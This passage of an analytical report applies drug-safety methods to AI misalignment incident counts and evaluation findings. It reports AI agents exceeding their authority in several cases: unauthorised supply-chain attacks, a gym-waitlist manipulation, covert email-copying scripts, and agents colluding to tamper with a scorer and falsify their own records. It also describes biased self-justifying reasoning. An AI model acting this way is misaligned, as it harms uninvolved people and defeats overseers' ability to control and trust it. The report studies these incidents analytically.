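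Still, the denominator measures talk about AI rather than use of it. A scandal that prompted thousands of jokes could add to the screened posts and lower the ratio without any change in model behavior. The team also compared incidents with posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction, which rose only 1.3 times. With that comparison, the monthly totals give a ratio of 3.9, so the result depends partly on which posts are used for comparison.

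Neither 4.9 nor 2.9 distinguishes worse model behaviour from increased use. If people use a model twice as much and its failure rate stays the same, it will produce twice as many incidents.

A shift towards agents could have a similar effect even without an increase in total use. Suppose chatbots produce one reportable incident per million sessions and agents produce ten. If agents grow from 5% of sessions to 50%, the average rises from 1.45 per million to 5.5, nearly four times as high, although no product has become worse. Some shift of this kind is likely here, since many of the incidents involve agents that edit code or manage files.

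Users may also have become more willing to post. The matplotlib incident, at the start of the study's last month, may have taught people to recognise similar behaviour and publish the evidence. A better screenshot can raise a post's score from 4 to 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect changes in the models, more use of agents, or more attention to well-documented cases.

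### The Observatory's later counts

The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), whose headline gives a total of 1,664 for the year up to that point. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, citing the Guardian, reports 338 incidents from 9 July to 7 August.

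These periods differ in length, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The near doubling from June to July made headlines, but July's daily average was about the same as in February and March. The count had fallen by roughly half in between. Steadily worsening models would not explain that fall, but changes in use, posting habits or the Observatory's method might. An analyst would need the number of screened posts for June and July to calculate a ratio like the 2.9 above.

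According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory expects its figures to be too low because they depend on posts on X. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. In one case from outside that group, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another person from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could get a place. The person removed might never have learned that an AI agent was responsible.

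Other databases give very different totals. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The OECD monitor, which collects news reports, has one entry for the whole July surge, covering more than 300 of the Observatory's incidents. Adding these totals would count some incidents twice, and the differences between them reflect sources and definitions more than the behavior of AI models.

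### When a ratio points the wrong way

A developer or regulator might want to know whether one model deceives users more than others do. The following figures are invented.

| | Model A | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of deception | 40 | 100 |
| All reports | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Deception as a share of reports | 2% | 1% |
| Sessions | 100 million | 100 million |
| Deception reports per million sessions | 0.4 | 1.0 |

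Deception makes up twice as large a share of Model A's reports as of the other models' reports, so Model A's reporting ratio for deception is 2. A drug with that ratio might well be flagged. But people used Model A for as many sessions as all the other models combined and sent in only 40% as many reports of deception about it, so its reported rate per session is lower than theirs.

The two results differ because Model A has few reports of any kind, for which there are at least two possible reasons. Model A may have fewer other faults, such as wrong answers or crashes. Deception would then look prominent only because there are few other complaints, and 0.4 would be the fairer figure. Or its users may be less likely to report problems. If they report only a fifth as often as other users, their 40 reports correspond to 200 from users who report at the usual rate, and Model A does deceive people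 twice as often.

An analyst therefore needs to know how readily each model's users report problems, as well as how much each model is used. The unit of use also matters, because one session may be a single question while another may be an agent working overnight and taking a thousand actions. If Model A's users mostly ask single questions, a low rate of reports per session may still be a high rate per action.

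### Why copies of a model are not independent patients

Two patients who take the same tablet differ in age, genes, diet and other illnesses. If both develop the same rare condition, the tablet is one of the few things they have in common, so the second case adds considerable evidence that the tablet was the cause. Two copies of a model, however, have identical weights and differ only in their inputs and the randomness of their outputs.

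Users of the same coding tool also share its system prompt and scaffolding. Ten reports from them may show only that one combination of model, prompt and task fails in one way, without identifying which part is at fault. The reports would be much better evidence against the model if each came from a different tool.

Suppose Model A's 40 reports fall into four clusters of ten, each with its own tool and type of task. An investigator who finds that one report in a cluster came from a misread instruction will probably find the same for the other nine. Statisticians describe this with a within-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if reports in the same cluster are no more alike than reports from different clusters, and 1 if they always agree. With m reports in each cluster, the effective number of independent reports is:

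n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] = 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 4.9

With a correlation of 0.8, the 40 reports carry about as much information as five independent ones. If all 40 were independent, Model A's ratio of 2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.9. A rough correction for the clusters widens it to between 0.8 and 5.0, so the excess could easily be due to chance. The real correlation is unknown, and an assessor would have to estimate it by investigating several reports from each cluster.

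This correction concerns the strength of the evidence about the model and doesn't reduce the harm to the 40 deceived users.

Removing duplicate posts can still leave one fault counted as several incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts that described an event in similar language. They then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough, and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. Because this procedure looks for posts about the same event, ten users who had the same fault on ten computers would probably still count as ten incidents.

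The procedure can also merge separate incidents. If Claude deleted files for two unconnected users in the same month, and both described it in similar words, the procedure might count the two incidents as one. The team acknowledges that the true number of incidents could be higher or lower than 698.

The study compared daily counts in the first and last months and found that chance would almost never produce such a difference (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹² in one test). The tests treat each day as independent, but a new model or a widely shared post can raise the count for weeks, so the p-value overstates the certainty of the rise. An increase from 2 to 10 incidents a day is still too large to dismiss as noise, though the tests do not show what caused it.

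### Pooling versions of a model

Assessors can pool reports on different brands of a drug because the active substance is the same. AI products have no equivalent constant, because a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Suppose that Model A's reports come from two versions. The old version has 10 reports of deception among 1,500, or 0.7%, and the new one has 30 among 500, or 6%. Dividing by the 1% for other models gives a ratio of 0.7 for the old version and 6 for the new one. Pooling the versions gives a ratio of 2, which describes neither and would delay the discovery that the update had caused a problem.

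Splitting the data by version also makes each sample smaller. If the developer released six minor updates during that period and the 30 reports were spread evenly among them, each would have only five, and even fewer independent ones if some reports were clustered. A reasonable compromise is to start with exact versions and combine them only if their training and system prompts are nearly the same and their ratios are similar. However, many reports from the public give only the product name, so outsiders often cannot separate the versions.

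The Observatory's monthly total combines all companies' models. It could rise because every model became worse, because one popular model did, or because users moved from a model that rarely misbehaves to one that misbehaves more often.

### Adjusting counts for exposure

Two proposals from 2026 try to make incident counts more informative by borrowing methods from public health. Neither is specific to misalignment. Simon Mylius, who co-wrote *Scheming in the wild*, worked on both.

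*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a question that must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For the invented software firm, the question might be "Each month, in how many of the coding sessions where a model can edit tests does it alter a test to hide a fault?"

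The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best source is a direct measurement, such as a mandatory register. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst should not give an estimate. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

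Comparing the trends leads to one of four classes, or to none:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |
| Unclassifiable | Either trend is too uncertain | Either trend is too uncertain |

The method also calculates how uncertain the classification is. Suppose incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, as in *Scheming in the wild*, while use of agents tripled. Incidents per use then rose by a factor of 1.6, which would count as escalating. Suppose also that each of the four underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. A computer can draw many random values within those limits and classify each result. About 72% of the draws would be classified as escalating, but 22% would be classified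 as mitigating, which calls for a very different response. The tripling and the factor of 2 are invented. Better usage data would narrow the uncertainty.

Comparing trends helps with reporting bias only if the bias is stable. If users post one incident in 1,000 in both periods, that fraction cancels out of the comparison. If they begin to post one in 500, reported harm doubles even if real harm stays the same. Public attention to misalignment has grown, so a stable reporting rate is hard to assume.

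Entries in incident databases can also differ greatly in how much harm they record. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on conversations in which AI systems encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of cases behind those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 records, including one based on a statement by OpenAI, described problems among large groups of users. Much of the difference between this increase and the sixfold increase in records may reflect what companies chose to disclose.

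### Classifying harms by epidemic phase

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a different output. During an epidemic, health agencies often have to act before they can measure infections precisely, so they decide which phase the outbreak has reached. The proposal defines six phases for a type of AI harm:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
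2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear sporadically and remain rare relative to use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls are in place.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

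Before choosing a phase, analysts correct the counts in three steps. They first allow for late reports. If only 40% of incidents usually reach a database within three months, a recent count of 20 probably represents about 50. They then divide by exposure, and finally try to remove the effect of media attention. For fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the researchers used the popularity of open-source deepfake software on GitHub to estimate exposure and Google searches to estimate media attention.

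Correcting for attention could remove part of the real change. People search for deepfakes more when deepfake fraud becomes more common, so attributing the extra reports to publicity may understate the growth of the problem.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the method, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had only 75 incidents with such cars over 128 months. More than half of the months had none, and reports took an average of 170 days to arrive. Abraham and colleagues compared this record with the mandatory reports and concluded that statistical models alone are inadequate for judging risk. They had also given their main model six states to match the six phases, because there were too few incidents to estimate the right number from the data.

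They therefore recommend that a panel of experts choose the phase, using the corrected counts as one source of evidence. The panel can consider factors that a model of counts cannot include, such as a new safeguard or a change in where companies use a system. But another panel might choose a different phase.

For misalignment, the boundary between "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion" would probably be the hardest to judge. Incidents count as rapid expansion only if they grow faster than use, and the Observatory's figures cannot show whether they do.

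### What developers' logs would allow

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork because it knows how often people use each version of its models and, in many cases, which tools that version could operate. It can also search unreported sessions for misconduct.

Suppose Model A's developer chooses 100,000 of its 100 million sessions at random, and trained reviewers find deception in 20 of them. The estimated rate is 0.02%, or about 20,000 sessions in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12,000 to 31,000. Users had reported only 40 sessions. If other developers did the same, using the same definition of deception, comparing the rates would show whether Model A deceives people more or less often than its competitors, regardless of how readily each model's users complain.

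Random sampling is inefficient for rare behaviour. If a model disables its own monitoring once in a million sessions, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain no example. The developer could instead run an automated classifier on every session and have people review some of the sessions it flags. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged sessions to estimate how much the classifier missed.

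With logs, a developer can also calculate rates per action as well as per session, compare a version with its predecessor on the same kind of task, and count near misses. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). The agent never ran the scripts, so a count of public complaints would probably have missed the case.

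Developers' records may contain far more incidents than the public counts. According to unnamed sources in an Axios report, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in September 2026 (summarised in Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*). This figure has no denominator, and it is not comparable with the Observatory's 1,664 because it includes incidents from internal tests as well as real use. OpenAI expected its review to take months because staff had to assess each case.

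Even with complete logs, reviewers still have to separate misalignment from confusion, and both they and the classifier may miss actions that a model conceals well. Developers could protect privacy by publishing only totals, such as the number of sessions, flags and confirmed incidents for each model version and type of tool. Outsiders would then have the denominator they now lack, but they could not verify the number of confirmed incidents without access to some of the sessions.

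## Testing a signal with experiments and follow-up studies

More reports of the same kind have the same biases, whether they concern a drug or an AI model. After regulators validate and confirm a drug signal, they look for evidence collected in a different way, such as from a trial, a hospital register or a laboratory experiment. Investigators of AI incidents have begun to do something similar.

### What assessment adds after validation

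Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* that assessors weigh all the relevant evidence using criteria broadly based on nine viewpoints that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include the strength of an association, its consistency across studies, the order of events, a relation to dose, biological plausibility and experimental evidence. Like the validation checklist, they have no set score that a signal must reach.

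Each kind of study deals with a particular rival explanation.

| Study | Rival explanation it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People who take the drug were less healthy to begin with | Too few participants to reveal rare reactions |
| Cohort study, which follows a defined group | People reported more cases, but no more people fell ill | The group may differ from the people it is compared with |
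| Health-record comparison with another drug for the same illness | The illness under treatment caused the event | The other drug may cause or prevent the event |
| Self-controlled study, which compares periods in the same person's life | Lasting differences between people, such as genes | A person's health can change between periods |
| Laboratory work on mechanism | The event followed the drug by coincidence | A mechanism that works in a test tube may not operate in patients |

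Health records are more useful for testing a suspicion than for producing one. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and most of those used the data to assess a signal from elsewhere. Researchers in a British pilot study screened primary-care records and reviewed about 500 statistical signals, but closed more than 400 at validation and found no new adverse reactions. Norén and colleagues want regulators to use such records more widely, so they had little reason to understate the successes.

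### Clotting after the AstraZeneca vaccine

On 7 March 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. One recipient had died with clots in several blood vessels, and another had developed a clot in the lungs. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and many other European countries followed within days. The European Medicines Agency knew of 30 reports of clots among almost 5 million recipients, no more than would normally occur in that many people.

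Some of the cases were unusual because the patients had low counts of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Patients with few platelets usually bleed too easily, but these patients had clots, often in the veins that drain the brain (cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, or CVST).

The PRAC, the agency's safety committee, gave a preliminary view on 18 March, when about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. It had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, still fewer than expected. But it had examined 18 cases of CVST and 7 of disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC), in which clots form throughout the bloodstream. Nine of these 25 patients had died. The committee compared the number of cases in people under 50 with the number it expected within 14 days of vaccination.

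| Condition, under age 50 | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| CVST | 1.35 | 12 |
| DIC | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

The ratio for CVST is 12 / 1.35, or 8.9. CVST is so rare that nobody knew its normal rate precisely, but even if the true rate had been three times the assumed one, the ratio would still have been about 3. The committee also found no sign of a fault in particular batches or factories. It concluded that a link was possible but not proven.

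Laboratory work made it much less likely that publicity had inflated the count or that COVID-19, which itself causes clots, was responsible. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues, 2021) described 11 patients in Germany and Austria who fell ill 5 to 16 days after vaccination. Their illness resembled a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin, though none of them had received heparin before falling ill. In that reaction, patients make antibodies against a protein called platelet factor 4 (PF4), and these antibodies activate platelets, which form clots and leave fewer platelets in the blood.

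The team then examined blood from 28 patients who had antibodies against PF4, and every patient's serum activated platelets in the laboratory when PF4 was present. Activation stopped when the researchers blocked the receptor through which such antibodies act. A Norwegian team independently found high levels of the antibodies in five more patients. The German group later tested 281 vaccinated health workers and found antibodies against PF4 in 19, but none of these activated platelets. News coverage that prompts doctors to report clots cannot explain the presence of platelet-activating antibodies in patients' blood.

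On 7 April, the PRAC concluded that the product information should list unusual clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect. By then it had reviewed 62 cases of CVST and 24 of clots in abdominal veins, of which 18 were fatal. It considered an immune response like the one to heparin a plausible explanation and judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. The German paper appeared on 9 April, but the team had released its first results in March. The whole process took a month, compared with about five months for an ordinary signal.

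The cohort study *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S in Denmark and Norway* (Pottegård, Lund and colleagues, May 2021) used national registers to follow 281,264 people who had received a first dose. It found 59 clots in veins, compared with an expected 30. Clots in the brain's veins were about 20 times as common as expected (95% confidence interval 8 to 42), an excess of 2.5 per 100,000 people. Registers record hospital diagnoses whether or not anyone suspects a vaccine, so the excess did not depend on willingness to report. The vaccinated people were also healthier than average (15 died, compared with an expected 44), so poor health is unlikely to explain the clots.

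The trials were too small to settle the question. In AstraZeneca's US trial, 21,583 people received the vaccine and there were no cases of CVST. An excess risk of 2.5 per 100,000 would have produced only about half a case on average in a group that size. By the same calculation that applies to clean replays, zero cases in this group can exclude only a risk above about 1 in 7,200.

### A signal that further study refuted

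In July 2023, the PRAC began reviewing about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss. Iceland's medicines agency had raised the signal. Depression is common among people with obesity or diabetes, so many of these patients might have had suicidal thoughts even without the drugs.

Wang, Volkow and colleagues (2024), in *Association of semaglutide with risk of suicidal ideation in real-world patients*, tested that explanation with US health records. They matched 52,783 people with overweight or obesity who took semaglutide to the same number who took other weight-loss medicines. Over six months, doctors recorded suicidal thoughts for the first time in 0.11% of the semaglutide group and 0.43% of the other group.

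This result does not show that semaglutide prevents suicidal thoughts. Some of the comparison medicines contain bupropion, which carries its own warning about suicidal thoughts, and the records include only thoughts that patients mentioned to a doctor. But if semaglutide often caused suicidal thoughts, a comparison this large should have shown some sign of it. The PRAC also considered trial data and a separate European Medicines Agency study of European records. In April 2024, it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and left the product information unchanged.

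The semaglutide signal began with far more reports than the PRAC had of unusual clots in March 2021. But the clotting reports described a rare and distinctive illness, and each new kind of evidence supported the same conclusion.

### A simulation with a known number of runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and published the results on 28 September. The model worked on a simulated security exercise, so it could not reach any live system. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

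According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

rate ratio = 29.2% / 6.3% ≈ 4.6

Outsiders cannot calculate this ratio from public reports, because they don't know how much people use each model or what fraction of its attacks people report. If people used GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra and reported the same fraction of each model's attacks, Sol would have about twice as many reports despite its lower rate. In a simulation, investigators choose the number of runs and can read every transcript, so they know both figures. They can also give both models the same task and tools.

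Chance still makes the result imprecise. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the ratio of their attack rates would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 15. With 96 runs each, the interval would be about 2 to 11. If GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 48 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, about the same as the rate measured for Sol.

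AISI tested one rival explanation by giving GPT-6 Astra clearer instructions, which limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Even then, it occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its attacks. Another possible cause is the simulation's automated reply to requests for permission. The two older models never asked permission, but GPT-6 Astra often did before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. A human supervisor might have refused. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

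The 29.2% figure does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and few customers give a model a security exercise and let it run unsupervised. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model might have behaved differently if it had believed the targets were real. AISI still considers similar behaviour possible outside a simulation, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents.

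The ratio of 4.6 is probably more robust than either rate, because both models faced the same artificial conditions. But it could change or even reverse on other tasks. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion does not contradict AISI's result. Similarly, a drug can cause one side effect more often than an older drug but fewer side effects in total.

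### Misconfigured evaluations as a rival cause

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an environment that another company had built. The prompts had wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

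Given the misconfiguration, the models may have believed their targets were fictional and attacked them as instructed, which would not be misalignment in the usual sense. Anthropic favoured this view in July because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, after a fuller investigation, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

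Much of the new evidence came from replays in which researchers edited the transcript to test whether each model would stop if it had better information.

| Model | Description of its target | Researchers' change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Stronger hints that the system was real | Little change in harmful actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the system was live | No attacks by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
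| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | Stopped in 100% of runs, against 5.5% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack | A significant fall in attacks |

The same fault in the environment exposed different problems in the two models. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but made an unjustified assumption about permission. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. When researchers gave this second model an explicit way to end the task, it always gave up soon after losing its original target, which suggests that the lack of an exit contributed to its conduct.

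Claude Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in the original run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also describes the model as reckless, meaning that it continued with its task despite possible harm to others.

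Momentum from earlier turns also affected the model's behavior. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder of the task's scope just before a harmful action, but in only 40% when they inserted it three turns earlier. A replay that begins shortly before the harmful act may therefore overstate how readily a model would begin the same course of action, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

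A separate incident involved no misconfiguration, because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Such a large difference in the same context is strong evidence that something about Mythos 5 contributed to the attack.

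AISI also edited the summary of earlier events given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which the explicit statement stopped Mythos 5. But the replays concerned different incidents and began at different points, and a summary that describes an attack already in progress may itself make the model more likely to continue. Neither result should be treated as a general rule about whether the model stops when it knows that people are real.

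Anthropic believes such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are active. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. But the transcripts included evaluations and training runs, so the search cannot establish how often such incidents occur in customer use. Biased reasoning may also occur outside security work. Anthropic had already seen another model, Claude Fable 5, rationalise price-fixing in a business test after describing it as unethical.

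Misconfiguration resembles a dosing error in medicine. It explains how the harm became possible, and the developer should fix it. But just as a dosing error can reveal that a drug damages the liver, a misconfiguration can reveal a problem with the model, so the assessor still has to ask whether a safer model would have stopped in the same situation.

### The review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records at its offices for six days. Two were employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents'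 reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

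This happened partly because the test gave many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete, which its designers had not intended. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

Given this finding, removing impossible tasks might have removed the agents' reason to attack, but better protection for the answers would not have. The finding also weakens the explanation that the agents misunderstood their instructions, because many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway.

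A forensic review can reconstruct motives and events in more detail than any count of reports, but it depends on how complete and accurate the records are. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read by hand, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the records, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified the record of their own actions on a small scale. Assessors of drug reactions also have to allow for missing laboratory results, but rarely for results that the patient has altered.

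The arrangement with OpenAI imposed other limits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where it notes this in the published text. METR also acknowledges considering how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. But OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more data after the team asked about gaps, which makes a selective account less likely.

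The review gives no rate for ordinary deployment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but dividing 700 by that number would be misleading because the agents influenced one another. One set up the main message board, and hundreds of others joined a project already under way, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 for estimating a rate. A customer's coding agent may also face a task it cannot complete and an automatic check it can tamper with, so METR's finding still gives developers a specific reason to test that situation.

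### Can interpretability play the part of mechanism?

A plausible mechanism can make weak evidence against a drug more coherent. In *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*, Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues (2023) describe four patients in Italy who developed mild disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC) within a day of receiving obinutuzumab, a leukaemia drug. The reporting odds ratio was 213.6, but all four reports came from the same haematologist, and each case scored only "possible" on the Naranjo scale. All four patients also completed their treatment without the DIC recurring, whereas a recurrence would normally be evidence against the drug.

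Earlier laboratory studies offered an explanation. Obinutuzumab can release inflammatory proteins that promote clotting. Their levels peak on the first day of treatment and are close to zero both a week later and on the first day of the second cycle. This would explain both the rapid onset and the absence of a relapse. European regulators added DIC to the product information in February 2022. Still, Valdiserra and colleagues looked for a mechanism after the signal had appeared, and a determined search can often find one. The evidence about PF4 was much stronger because researchers found the antibodies in the affected patients and could block their effect.

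Investigators hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can show whether the model represented its target as real when it wrote that the target was simulated. If it did, the act would look less like a mistake.

Anthropic applied two tools for reading a model's internal activity to the Mythos 5 incident. One describes the activity in ordinary language, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally comes before a particular word. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had a description from the first tool indicating that the environment was real. With the second tool, activity associated with words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched sample.

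These findings are weak. Some of the first tool's descriptions can be made up, and a few may simply restate the text. For example, when Mythos 5 answered a question by arguing that it was in a simulation, the tool sometimes described it as building a justification, which is literally what it was doing. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive by themselves. It was more confident in its earlier safety document for the model, where it wrote that interpretability showed Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

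The clotting case suggests how researchers could get stronger evidence. They would look for the same internal signal in other incidents of the same kind, then check that it was absent when models made honest mistakes, much as the German group tested vaccinated people who had remained well. Anthropic made a small start with its internal research model. It found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

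The decisive test would be to suppress the signal inside the model and see whether its behaviour changed, as blocking the receptor stopped platelets from activating. Anthropic's edited replays changed what the model read or wrote, so they tested the effect of information rather than of an internal state. Until researchers run this suppression test on an incident and other groups repeat it, an assessor could reasonably treat an interpretability finding as a reason to run more replays, but not as proof of a motive.

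## Ranking signals by seriousness and novelty

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on its records. No developer can examine every misalignment report that closely, and drug regulators can't order a register study for every signal, so both have to decide what to pursue first, based on how likely a finding is to be true and how much harm the problem would do if it were real. A grave accusation with weak evidence needs different treatment from a minor fault that nobody disputes.

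### The EU ranking criteria

Drug regulators call this step prioritisation. The PRAC does it formally after a rapporteur has confirmed a signal, but the European Medicines Agency expects every organisation to do it continuously from detection onwards. Prioritisation aims to find signals that suggest an important risk to patients or public health, or that could significantly change a medicine's balance of benefit and risk. The table applies the considerations in Module IX to the invented migraine tablet.

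| Consideration | Migraine tablet and pancreatitis |
|---|---|
| Severity, seriousness, outcome, reversibility and scope for prevention | Pancreatitis can kill, though most patients recover; doctors cannot yet predict who is at risk |
| Number of people exposed and estimated frequency | Many users, perhaps one extra case per 100,000 |
| Exposure of vulnerable groups, or of people who use the medicine in unusual ways | Some patients may take extra tablets during a bad attack |
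| Effects of stopping treatment, and other options | Migraines return, but other medicines exist |
| Expected extent of regulatory action | Probably a new entry in the product information |
| Likelihood that related medicines share the reaction | Unknown until assessors examine the class |

Assessors have to decide how much each of these rows counts, because Module IX assigns no weights. The effects of stopping treatment often count against strong action. A regulator may tolerate liver damage from the only drug for a fatal cancer but not from one of ten similar painkillers. Module IX adds that a signal likely to cause public concern, for example during mass vaccination, may deserve special attention. Publicity may lead patients to stop a medicine they need, even though it doesn't make the reaction itself more harmful.

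Seriousness has a fixed meaning in these rules. A reaction is serious if it:

- causes death;
- threatens the patient's life;
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
- causes significant disability;
- causes a birth defect.

The ICH guideline on post-approval safety data also lets assessors count other medically important events as serious, such as one that needs treatment to prevent an outcome on this list. Seriousness is different from severity, which describes how intense an event is. A severe migraine is rarely serious in this sense, but even a mild heart attack is serious because it puts the patient in hospital.

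Module IX doesn't list novelty among its ranking criteria, probably because assessors have already checked during validation whether a signal is known. Norén and colleagues do include it, along with the strength of the evidence.

### Urgent notification and early protection

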